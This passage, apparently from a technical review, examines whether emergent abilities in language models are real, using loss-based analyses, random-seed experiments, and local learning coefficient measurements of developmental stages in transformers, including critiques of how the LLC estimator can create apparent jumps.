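A more promising way to connect size and training time is to replace both with the loss on the training text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each on 12 tasks. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

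Scores from all three large models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A half-trained large model and a fully trained smaller one got about the same scores if their losses were equal. The same scores formed separate curves for most tasks when plotted against computation.

On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

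Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To translate a loss threshold $\eta$ into a model size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of training text,

$$L(N) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ and $a$ are positive constants. The loss falls below $\eta$ once

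$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/a}.$$

For example, suppose $L_{\infty}$ is 1.8, $a$ is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.6. To get to 2.2, the excess over 1.8 has to halve from 0.8 to 0.4, which takes about ten times as many parameters. Any single model that reaches the 2.2 threshold does so at a particular training step. A bend in the curve across model sizes and a bend in the curve of one training run would then be the same event, plotted against size in one case and training step in the other.

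Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold depends on the metric by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct choice stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold and then rose. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but it can improve even when a model's answers don't depend on the question. In the version they use, which adds up the squared errors over all options, a model that is always certain the answer is A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models in the study never did better than 0.75.

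Du and colleagues have a good reply to one of the critique's main pieces of evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took steady improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores as a sign that the jumps were artifacts. Du and colleagues recalculated what guessing would score on those tasks and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model did better. Their recalculation is uncertain because they had to guess how the original plot was normalised. Even so, a continuous metric can improve smoothly while a model is merely becoming less overconfident.

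Berti and colleagues describe the improvement below the 2.2 threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". The curve therefore has an elbow, like the ones Wei and colleagues found in LaMDA's loss, rather than a jump. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams. The mathematics problems require an exactly correct final answer, so the critique could still explain the threshold on those problems.

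Loss also works as a common coordinate only under controlled conditions. It depends on the training text and on how that text is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one project can't be compared directly with a loss of 2.2 in another. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but differed greatly in what they could do once the data distribution shifted.

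Du and colleagues' curves connect the scores of large and small models, but they leave another gap in the geometric argument. They don't show that a large model's checkpoint and a small finished model with the same loss have the same circuits or degeneracy. The ResNet18 experiments showed that networks with equal loss can have different estimated LLCs.

Some evidence applies directly to the critique because it also concerns model size. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many facts models of different sizes memorised. Memorisation began abruptly at a certain model size, and the transition remained when they measured validation loss instead.

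### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues' *quantization model* is a proposal about why a smooth loss and sudden abilities can occur together. (It has nothing to do with the quantization that compresses a model's weights.) In Zhao's summary, a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and skill $i$ is needed for a fraction $p_i$ of predictions. If every missing skill is equally costly when needed, then

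$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_{i \text{ not yet learned}} p_i.$$

The network learns the most frequently used skills first, and the long tail of rare skills makes the loss fall smoothly. If $p_i$, the frequency of the $i$-th most common skill, is proportional to $1/i^2$, the loss remaining after the first $n$ skills is roughly proportional to $1/n$. With 10 skills learned, 5.8% of the original loss is left, with 100 it is 0.6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.06%. The loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned, and also in model size if that number grows as a power of size. Learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, which would be hard to see on a loss curve, but the model goes from failing to passing a test that requires exactly that skill.

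A more detailed version uses many parity problems whose frequencies follow a power law. The learning curve for each problem is S-shaped, and the point at which it rises depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training. In the quantization model, increasing any of the three moves a network further along the same list of skills, so a sudden change during training and a jump between model sizes could both occur when a network learns the same skill.

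The quantization model gives a precise reason not to infer gradual learning from a smooth overall loss, but it doesn't show that language models learn this way. If an ability is a single skill, the model implies that the probability of the right answer on questions that need it should jump, as should every continuous metric calculated from that probability. In the critique's data, however, GPT-3's token edit distance on arithmetic improved gradually. A defender of the model could answer that addition is many skills, such as separate digit sums and carries, that the network learns one after another. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test unless someone can identify the skills independently of the scores.

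If model size and training time move networks along the same list of skills, a single model should acquire skills during training in the order in which they appear across a family of finished models as size increases. One way to test this is to compare the two orders. An ability that appeared late in one and early in the other would count against a common list.

### Chance across random seeds

Most scaling curves have one trained network at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when one trains many networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. (The Zhao who wrote the monograph is a different person.) They ran experiments on four tasks:

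| Task | Networks | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | 1 to 8 layers, or widths of 64 to 1,024 | 250 |
| Addition with the digits reversed | 1 to 12 layers, or widths of 64 to 768 | 200 |
| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 80 |

They also ran MMLU on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with 80 seeds according to the main text but 20 according to the appendix.

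The addition networks were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and then tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the networks split into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed almost completely. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy rose mostly gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those networks.

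If training succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others, a scaling curve with one network per size depends on which seeds were used. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many seeds is a straight line, but a researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single step from failure to success. Another researcher with different seeds may see the step at a different size, or a curve that goes up, down and up again. Zhao and colleagues found both sharp and nearly linear scaling curves in their counting task by choosing different seeds.

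This partly supports both sides of the dispute. The step is real, because one network can do the task and the other can't, but it doesn't occur at a fixed model size. Model size affects the probability that a network can do the task, and that probability can change smoothly as size increases.

To answer the metric-artifact critique, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score. For each test sequence they took the largest loss on any one token, and then averaged over the set $X$ of sequences:

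$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_{i} \, L\left(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}), x_i\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $L$ is its loss on token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The score is a maximum of continuous functions, so it is also continuous, and a small change in the probabilities can't make it jump. Like exact match, it depends on the worst token, because averaging over the whole sequence would hide a single fatal mistake. The two clusters remained when this score was used.

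A continuous metric can still create false clusters, because a steep S-shaped function can push a single broad group of values towards its two ends. Accuracy and probability have this weakness, since both are limited to values between 0 and 1. The loss has no upper limit, so it can't squeeze failing networks together at the top in the same way. Clusters in the loss are therefore stronger evidence of distinct groups than clusters in accuracy, though it would help to know that networks in different clusters also differ internally.

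The question task comes closest to showing such a difference. Turning "The cat that can swim will sleep" into a question requires moving "will", the main auxiliary verb, rather than "can", the first one. The training questions fit both a rule that moves the main auxiliary and a rule that moves the first, and the test used sentences for which the rules give different answers. Networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each network had settled on a rule, but which rule depended on the seed, a split that the average accuracy alone would not show.

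The MMLU experiment is less convincing as evidence about emergent abilities. Training large models from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with random values and retrained the model on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, the smaller model's scores across seeds split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. The exam loss also split, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster ($p < 0.001$), while the loss on the training text formed one smooth group. The larger model scored about 25% or higher with every seed.

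But guessing would also score 25%. The networks in the lower cluster had not learned to answer in the required format, so much of the gap between the clusters is about format, not knowledge. Wei and colleagues' definition requires performance well above chance, which a move from 0% to 25% doesn't meet. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a skill needed for the exam can be all or nothing.

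Chance also can't explain all of the results. In the addition task, no network below a certain size succeeded. The cluster of successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads, when most networks of that size still failed. In the counting task, networks with one layer always failed on longer sequences, whatever their width. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. A single-seed curve would probably put the threshold too high, because the smallest network capable of the task would probably fail on that one seed.

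A performance curve for a population of models can also look smooth because it averages over many differences between them. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on one set of benchmarks and 4,569 on another, and found gradual curves with no sharp transitions. We would expect this result if each model's success were partly a matter of chance, but also if every model improved gradually, so the population curve can't be used to distinguish between the two.

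The share of successful seeds resembles the posterior share in the Bayesian theory. Both are proportions of networks with a certain solution, and both can rise smoothly even though each network either has the solution or doesn't. The missing hexagon in Chen and colleagues' training runs is a reason not to treat the two shares as the same number, even though doing so would connect the theory directly to scaling curves. Zhao and colleagues' experiments compare finished networks, so they can't show whether the successful ones reached their solution abruptly or gradually during training.

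## Changes in degeneracy measured during training

Finding out whether a network acquires a solution abruptly or gradually requires following it through training. Hoogland and colleagues did this for two small transformers, estimating the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that degeneracy "drives" development. In the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they dropped that word and left the question of cause to future work.

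### Ten stages in two transformers

The language model has two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The other model has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence has its own hidden vector $t$, and the model sees pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ with

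$$y_k = t^{\top}x_k + \text{noise}.$$

The model then has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Each sequence uses a different $t$, so the model must work it out from the earlier pairs instead of memorising it. This run lasted 500,000 steps.

Hoogland and colleagues put a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off. Only then did they look for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage. They labelled the stages LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model:

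| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Structure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | None reported | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Position information comes into use; later induction-circuit heads begin to connect | Predicts common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form | None reported |
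| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form | In-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | None reported | Predicts about zero, ignoring the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Embeddings lose dimensions; some heads settle on fixed attention patterns | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights near the output shrink to zero | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
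| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found | None found |

The LLC values look small for a model with 3 million parameters, partly because the estimator multiplies a difference in loss by $n\beta$, and Hoogland and colleagues set $n$ to the size of a sampling batch rather than the dataset. For the language model this makes $n\beta$ about 22, instead of the tens of thousands that a million samples would give. The LLC's fall of 1.57 in LM3 therefore means that random perturbations raised the loss by about 0.07 nats less at the end of the stage than at the start. The regression model used larger batches and a different kind of loss, so the sizes of its LLC changes can't be compared with the language model's.

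Across five random seeds for each model, LM1 to LM4 and all five regression stages appeared in every run, but LM5 split into further stages in three of the five language runs.

### How the language model developed

In LM1 the model learned *bigrams*, pairs of tokens that often occur together, such as "te" and "ll" in "tell". By the end of the stage, its predictions were only 0.3 nats away from the bigram frequencies in the training text. Erasing the model's information about the position of each token had almost no effect on the loss until then, but increased it from LM2 onwards. One would expect this if the model had started to use longer sequences, because that requires information about the order of the tokens.

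The induction circuit also began to form in LM2. A second-layer head can only use the output of a first-layer head if it reads from the same directions in the network's internal activity that the first-layer head writes to. The heads that would later make up the circuit began to line up in this way during LM2, before in-context learning improved. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit precede any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This claim is somewhat too strong for attention patterns, because they also report that some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token in LM2. But the heads clearly began to line up before in-context learning improved, so even an ability that appears quickly can develop slowly inside the network.

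The two first-layer heads in the circuit attended more and more to the previous token throughout both LM3 and LM4, while the two induction heads formed in LM4. The boundary between these stages therefore does not separate two finished steps.

The researchers fixed the stages first and then searched for changes to match them, so some of the matches may be easy to find. A network learns a lot in its first few thousand steps, and anyone checking enough measures would probably find a change in any long stretch of them. The match with the induction circuit is stronger evidence, because Olsson and colleagues had already defined the main measures of that circuit for a different purpose.

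LM5 is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a network's development from its LLC curve. The loss fell by 0.34 nats in this stage, almost as much as in LM4, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure or behaviour. They allow that their measures may have missed a change, or that the model may have improved through many small ones. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages.

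They also trained a one-layer language model. It shifted from bigrams to longer sequences at step 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model, but its estimated LLC had already levelled off once at step 400 and then fell until step 900. The same shift can therefore come at the end of a rise in estimated LLC in one network and at the end of a fall in another.

The order of the stages is evidence about whether networks gain the same skills in the same order as they train longer and as they get larger. Olsson and colleagues found that fully trained models without attention layers predict from bigrams, that one-layer models add simple three-token patterns, and that deeper models add induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues observe a similar progression within one training run. This gives some support to the idea of a shared order, but it covers only three steps, and size is measured here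 in layers rather than parameters. The agreement is also less surprising than it would be for unrelated skills, because a two-layer model has to have at least some simpler structure in place before it can form its induction circuit.

### When the LLC falls

In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and the estimated LLC both fell. This did not happen in any of the transitions that Chen and colleagues listed for the toy model of superposition. If these stages are dynamical transitions, they are evidence against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, unless the constants in the free energy offset the drop in LLC.

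These falls are too large and too regular to dismiss as noise. The regression model lost 56 of the 170 points it had gained in LR1 and LR2, while repeated estimates varied by only about 4 points on average. The fall in LM3 is small, but the stage appeared with every seed.

Hoogland and colleagues can partly explain the falls in the regression model's LLC. Transformers contain *layer normalization* steps, which rescale internal activity and then multiply each of its dimensions by a learned weight. In LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of these weights went to zero. Once a weight is zero, nothing from that dimension reaches the next matrix, so the matrix entries that would have processed it can vary without affecting the output. If the loss had depended quadratically on such an entry, freeing it lowers the LLC by $1/2$.

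The same argument applies to the embeddings, which partly lost a dimension late in LR2. Suppose one matrix feeds into another that has $D$ outputs. If the rank of the first matrix falls from $r$ to $r'$, then $D(r - r')$ parameters of the second become irrelevant, and the LLC falls by

$$\frac{D(r-r')}{2}.$$

With 64 outputs, losing a single dimension would lower the LLC by 32. In the real network, the rank fell only approximately and a normalization step lies between the two matrices, so this calculation shows how the LLC could fall but not by how much. Strictly, the weights would also have to become exactly zero. Hoogland and colleagues expect that weights below some threshold count as zero in practice, but they don't know the threshold or whether these collapses account for the whole decrease in the LLC.

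The training procedure did not explicitly push these weights towards zero, since it used neither *weight decay*, which penalises large weights, nor *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. Free energy may explain the collapse, because when two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower LLC. But an ideal Bayesian learner would have no reason to settle on the more complex solution first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that training did so because of some difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, and call a full account of these stages an open problem.

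LR3 and LR4 also show that a falling LLC needn't mean a better network. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse at learning from examples with unusually large inputs. Such examples are rare in the training data, and the LLC is an exponent for the average loss on that data, so the model's behaviour on them has little effect on the LLC.

There is no comparable explanation for the fall in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues say only that it may be related to interactions between heads.

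### One attention head at a time

A single number for a whole network can't tell anyone which part of it changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore divided the measurement up. Their *refined LLC* restricts it in two ways:

- The *weight-refined* LLC holds most of the network fixed and varies only the weights $V$ of one component, such as an attention head.
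- The *data-refined* LLC replaces the training text with another distribution $q'$, such as computer code.

One can apply both restrictions at once. If $\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings of $V$ near the trained values for which the loss on $q'$ changes by less than $\epsilon$, then

$$\lambda(w^*; V, q') = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

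This is the number of extra bits needed to specify the component each time the tolerance halves. Wang and colleagues estimate it by running the usual sampler on data from $q'$ and letting it change only the weights in $V$.

The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ illustrates the weight-refined LLC. At the point $(1,0)$, the loss with $w_1$ held fixed is $w_2^4$, so the refined LLC of $w_2$ is $1/4$. With $w_2$ held at 0, the loss is 0 for every $w_1$, so the refined LLC of $w_1$ is 0. At the origin, each parameter has a refined LLC of 0, but the two together have an LLC of $1/4$. Refined LLCs therefore don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole network, and a change that depends on several heads at once may not show up in any single head's refined LLC.

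Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues. The refined LLC curves of its heads looked alike early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering method, given only the shapes of these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram* heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps in them. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC had memorised more multigrams, while heads with a lower refined LLC carried out simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets. The clustering is good evidence that the LLC contains information about function, though the researchers labelled every head that didn't fit another type a multigram head, which makes a match with that group easier.

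The data-refined LLC led to a prediction that Wang and colleagues could test. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. If the LLC measures how much a head has learned about a kind of data, that head should be more specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as expected. This confirmation is modest because they judged it from a selection of examples, but it comes from an experiment that doesn't use the LLC.

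Their results may also help explain why the LLC fell during LM3. They measured the heads' refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. Around LM3, these LLCs began to fall relative to the heads' LLCs on the full training text. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the network losing some of what it had learned about simple multigrams while its layers begin to work together to predict more complicated ones. A network could plausibly become simpler for a while during such a reorganisation. But this is evidence about individual heads on artificial text, so it doesn't establish why the LLC of the whole network fell.

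More recent work replaces the LLC with *susceptibilities*, which measure how components respond when the data distribution shifts slightly towards a particular pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through training and maps them with UMAP, a method for visualising high-dimensional data. The induction circuit separates from the rest of the map during training, and a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens appears as a "spacing fin". The maps develop similarly with different random seeds. UMAP can distort distances, so the shapes on the map are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for measuring it.

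*Patterning* (2026) alters training to change such structures in a language model with 3 million parameters. One variant had a stunted spacing fin. Its susceptibilities differed most from the original model's for spacing tokens, the intended target, but those for numbers also changed somewhat.

### Sorting lists

A smaller network makes it easier to see what can change inside a network when its LLC falls. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. After outputting a number, the trained network attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than it and copies that number. Because the network is so small, the researchers could work out from the weights which numbers each head copies and track this during training.

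They distinguish three periods:

1. During roughly the first hundred steps the network learns to sort. The loss falls steeply and the estimated LLC rises.
2. The loss and the LLC level off. Both heads can copy numbers, but the ranges of numbers that they deal with overlap.
3. The heads divide the numbers between them, so that each covers separate ranges. The loss falls again, and this time the LLC falls too.

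The *circuit rank* also drops in the third period, having been constant until then. It is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that determine what the heads attend to and what they copy. Because it is computed directly from the weights, without sampling, its drop supports the LLC evidence that the network has become simpler. Dividing the work between the heads is also intuitively simpler, since neither has to handle the whole range.

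So a network can improve and become simpler at the same time, as in LM3, and here the structural reason is visible. The split also happened without weight decay, which agrees with the regression model's unforced collapse. However, the loss fell only on lists like those in training. It didn't improve in this period on lists whose numbers were closer together, so testing on such lists would not have revealed that the heads had reorganised.

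When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the network on lists with closer numbers (an average gap between neighbours of about 2.2, compared with 4.7 in the original lists), it developed similarly at first. Then the range of one head gradually shrank, until that head began to suppress the copying of numbers instead. The change of function was gradual, and a change in the training data that few people would think to record was enough to alter the final structure.

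### Two solutions with the same training loss

Grokking is a useful test for the LLC because the training loss hardly changes while the network goes from memorising to generalising. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats grokking as a move from one basin of the loss landscape to another. The paper separates the question of which basin is more probable under the Bayesian theory from the question of when gradient descent moves between them. The dataset stays the same size throughout training, so reaching a critical number of samples can't explain the delay before grokking.

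They trained networks with two layers of weights to add numbers modulo a prime $p$. The units between the layers square their inputs, so some LLCs can be calculated exactly. In the main experiment, they used $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$ such units, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds.

The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training examples almost immediately. Much later, the estimated LLC peaked and began to fall, and accuracy on new examples rose sharply. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so the estimate reflected a change that was not visible in the training loss or accuracy. This change supports their view that the network moves from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one.

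Their exact formulas support this view less well than they suggest. For a memorising solution, they derive an LLC between $\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$, and for a generalising one they derive $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$. With the values from the main experiment, this gives:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | $\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ | 27,136 |
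| Generalising | $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

By these formulas, the generalising solution is more complex than the memorising one for any $p$ and $K$, because $3p-1$ is always larger than $p$. The comparison is unfair, since the memorising formula treats the first layer of weights as frozen and counts only the directions in the second. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalising formula gives too high a value if the trained network effectively uses fewer than $K$ distinct units. The network would have to use no more than about a third of them to get below even the upper bound for memorising. The generalising formula correctly predicts that the final LLC grows linearly with both $p$ and $K$, but the evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from the estimates, not from the formulas.

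Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian. Like the LLC, it peaked before the network generalised and then fell. The two diverged only after accuracy had stopped improving, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. In this experiment, the LLC therefore did not detect the transition any better than curvature did. It was more useful afterwards, when the researchers think the network was still getting simpler while the directions it used became more sharply curved.

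### Models with billions of parameters

The Pythia models, an open family with public checkpoints, appear to be the largest language models for which researchers have tracked the LLC across training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

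The true LLC of such a model is unknown, so they compared the estimates with *compressibility* instead. They compressed each checkpoint more and more, for example by rounding its weights to fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. A network that tolerates a lot of compression presumably needs relatively little information to store its solution.

The theory gives a reason to expect a connection with the LLC. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset of $n$ samples by first describing a model and then encoding the data with its help. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but makes the encoded data shorter, and the best compromise is to allow an error of about $1/n$ per sample. Parameters that meet this tolerance fill a volume of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so picking out that region costs about $\lambda\log n$. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose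 excess length over the ideal one is

$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term},$$

where $m$ is the multiplicity. The proof assumes independent samples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and neither is true of language models trained on real text.

The experiments agreed with the theory. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress, and when the researchers compressed models by rounding weights, the LLC was linearly related to compressibility in bits over a large part of training. Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale. The check is useful but not completely independent, because rounding the weights also perturbs them, and both methods measure how much the loss rises. The comparison would not reveal an error that affected every kind of perturbation in the same way.

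They studied how the LLC relates to compression, not when particular abilities or circuits form. The matches between LLC stages and identified circuits still come from networks with at most a few million parameters. Most of the jump in three-digit addition took place between two GPT-3 models that are both larger than the largest Pythia model they studied.

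## Artifacts in the measurement of degeneracy

The estimated LLC doesn't depend on how anyone scores a benchmark, but researchers still have to choose how to measure it, so the metric-artifact critique can apply to it too. The estimate can make a gradual change look sudden, even in an example with only one parameter.

### A jump in a smooth landscape

Suppose the loss near a network's minimum is

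$$L(w) = w^4 + a\,w^2,$$

and $a$ grows slowly from zero during training. The loss surface changes smoothly throughout. The exact LLC is $1/4$ when $a$ is zero and $1/2$ for every positive $a$, however small, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum. Raising $a$ from zero to one billionth doubles the LLC while hardly changing the loss anywhere nearby. In this respect the exact LLC is as discontinuous as Exact String Match.

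At any fixed tolerance the jump disappears. The loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $w^2 < u$, where $u = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-a + \sqrt{a^2 + 4\epsilon}\right)$, so the volume is $V(\epsilon) = 2\sqrt{u}$. The effective exponent at that tolerance is the slope of $\log V$ against $\log \epsilon$:

$$\frac{d\log V}{d\log \epsilon} = \frac{u + a}{4u + 2a}$$

The estimator also works at a finite tolerance. With one parameter, its samples concentrate where the loss is within roughly $1/(n\beta)$ of the minimum, so a higher temperature (a smaller $\beta$) acts like a larger tolerance. If we leave out the pull towards the checkpoint, we can calculate what the estimator would return for this loss. With $a = 0.01$:

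| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Effective exponent | Estimated LLC at $n\beta = 1/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.266 |
| 0.0001 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.493 |

The estimated LLC is therefore a smoothed version of the exact one, but it can still rise steeply. The effective exponent depends only on $a/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and it covers the middle 80% of its rise while $a$ grows about twentyfold, from $0.2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $4.1\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100,000 training steps, that part of the rise takes about 39,000 steps at a tolerance of 0.01 but only about 390 at a tolerance of 0.000001. The same slowly changing landscape could therefore appear to change gradually or suddenly, depending on the tolerance.

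### Temperature as resolution

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) describe the inverse temperature $\beta$ as a "resolution dial". They break down the distribution of text into *modes*, patterns that link contexts to their continuations, and rank them by strength. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution. Under assumptions about how little the weak modes affect a network's gradients, they prove that LLC estimation is insensitive to modes below a certain threshold. An estimate then describes the loss surface for the simplified distribution rather than the full one.

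They argue that this explains why estimates can be reliable at checkpoints that aren't exact minima. A network might have finished learning the strong patterns while it is still improving on the weak ones. The same insensitivity makes transitions harder to detect, because a circuit that handles a rare pattern could form without changing the estimate. A flat LLC curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed inside the network.

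The LLC is defined in the limit of small loss tolerance, but the estimates in the transformer experiments describe a wide neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Dividing an estimated LLC by $n\beta$ gives the average amount by which the sampled networks' loss exceeds the checkpoint's. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the estimate rose by about 58 over the whole run, which corresponds to 2.7 nats when $n\beta$ is about 22. The model's loss fell by only 2.1 nats after LM1 ended at step 900. So unless the estimate started well below zero, the networks sampled around the final checkpoint had a higher average loss than the step-900 checkpoint, which had learned little beyond bigrams.

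Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a high temperature for a practical reason. At the theoretical setting, $\beta = 1/\log n$, the sampler has to take very small steps when the dataset is large, and the loss gradient then dominates the random noise that is meant to drive exploration. The sampler would need larger batches and much longer runs to compensate.

### Slopes and the pull towards the checkpoint

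A checkpoint from the middle of training usually lies on a slope in the loss landscape. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which estimates LLCs for networks that learn from rewards, says that near a local minimum the estimate can sensibly be read as an approximation to the true LLC. On a slope, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint stops it, so the average loss of its samples can be lower than the loss at the checkpoint.

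*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* works out the size of this effect for a perfectly straight slope. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\gamma$ the strength of the pull, the estimate is

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is negative even though the surface has no curvature, and its size depends on $\gamma$, which the researcher chooses. Hoogland and colleagues give $\gamma$ as 100 in their text and 200 in their table of settings. With 100, the formula gives about $-4.7\,\lVert g\rVert^2$, so a gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the whole fall of 1.57 in LM3. A change in steepness could therefore produce a fall of that size. This calculation doesn't show that LM3 is an artifact, because real loss surfaces curve upwards, which weakens the effect. The length of the gradient at each checkpoint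 would be simple to report alongside the LLC.

The pull also makes the estimate depend on curvature, which the exact LLC ignores. For a direction in which the loss is $a\,w^2$, the estimator returns

$$\frac{n\beta\,a}{2n\beta\,a + \gamma}$$

instead of $1/2$. The contribution reaches half of its full value at $a = \gamma/(2n\beta)$, which is about 2.3 with the language model's settings, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. In effect, the estimator counts the directions that are steep enough to resist the pull.

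This allows a gradual change to affect many directions at once. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit whose outgoing weight starts at zero, small changes to the incoming weights affect the loss in proportion to the square of the outgoing weight. As the outgoing weight grows ninefold, all the incoming directions go together from a tenth to nine tenths of their full contribution to the estimated LLC. A unit with hundreds of incoming weights would then raise the estimate a lot, even though the only change was steady growth in one weight. Whether that counts as an artifact is debatable, since the network really has started to use the unit. But the timing of the rise would depend on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as well as on the network.

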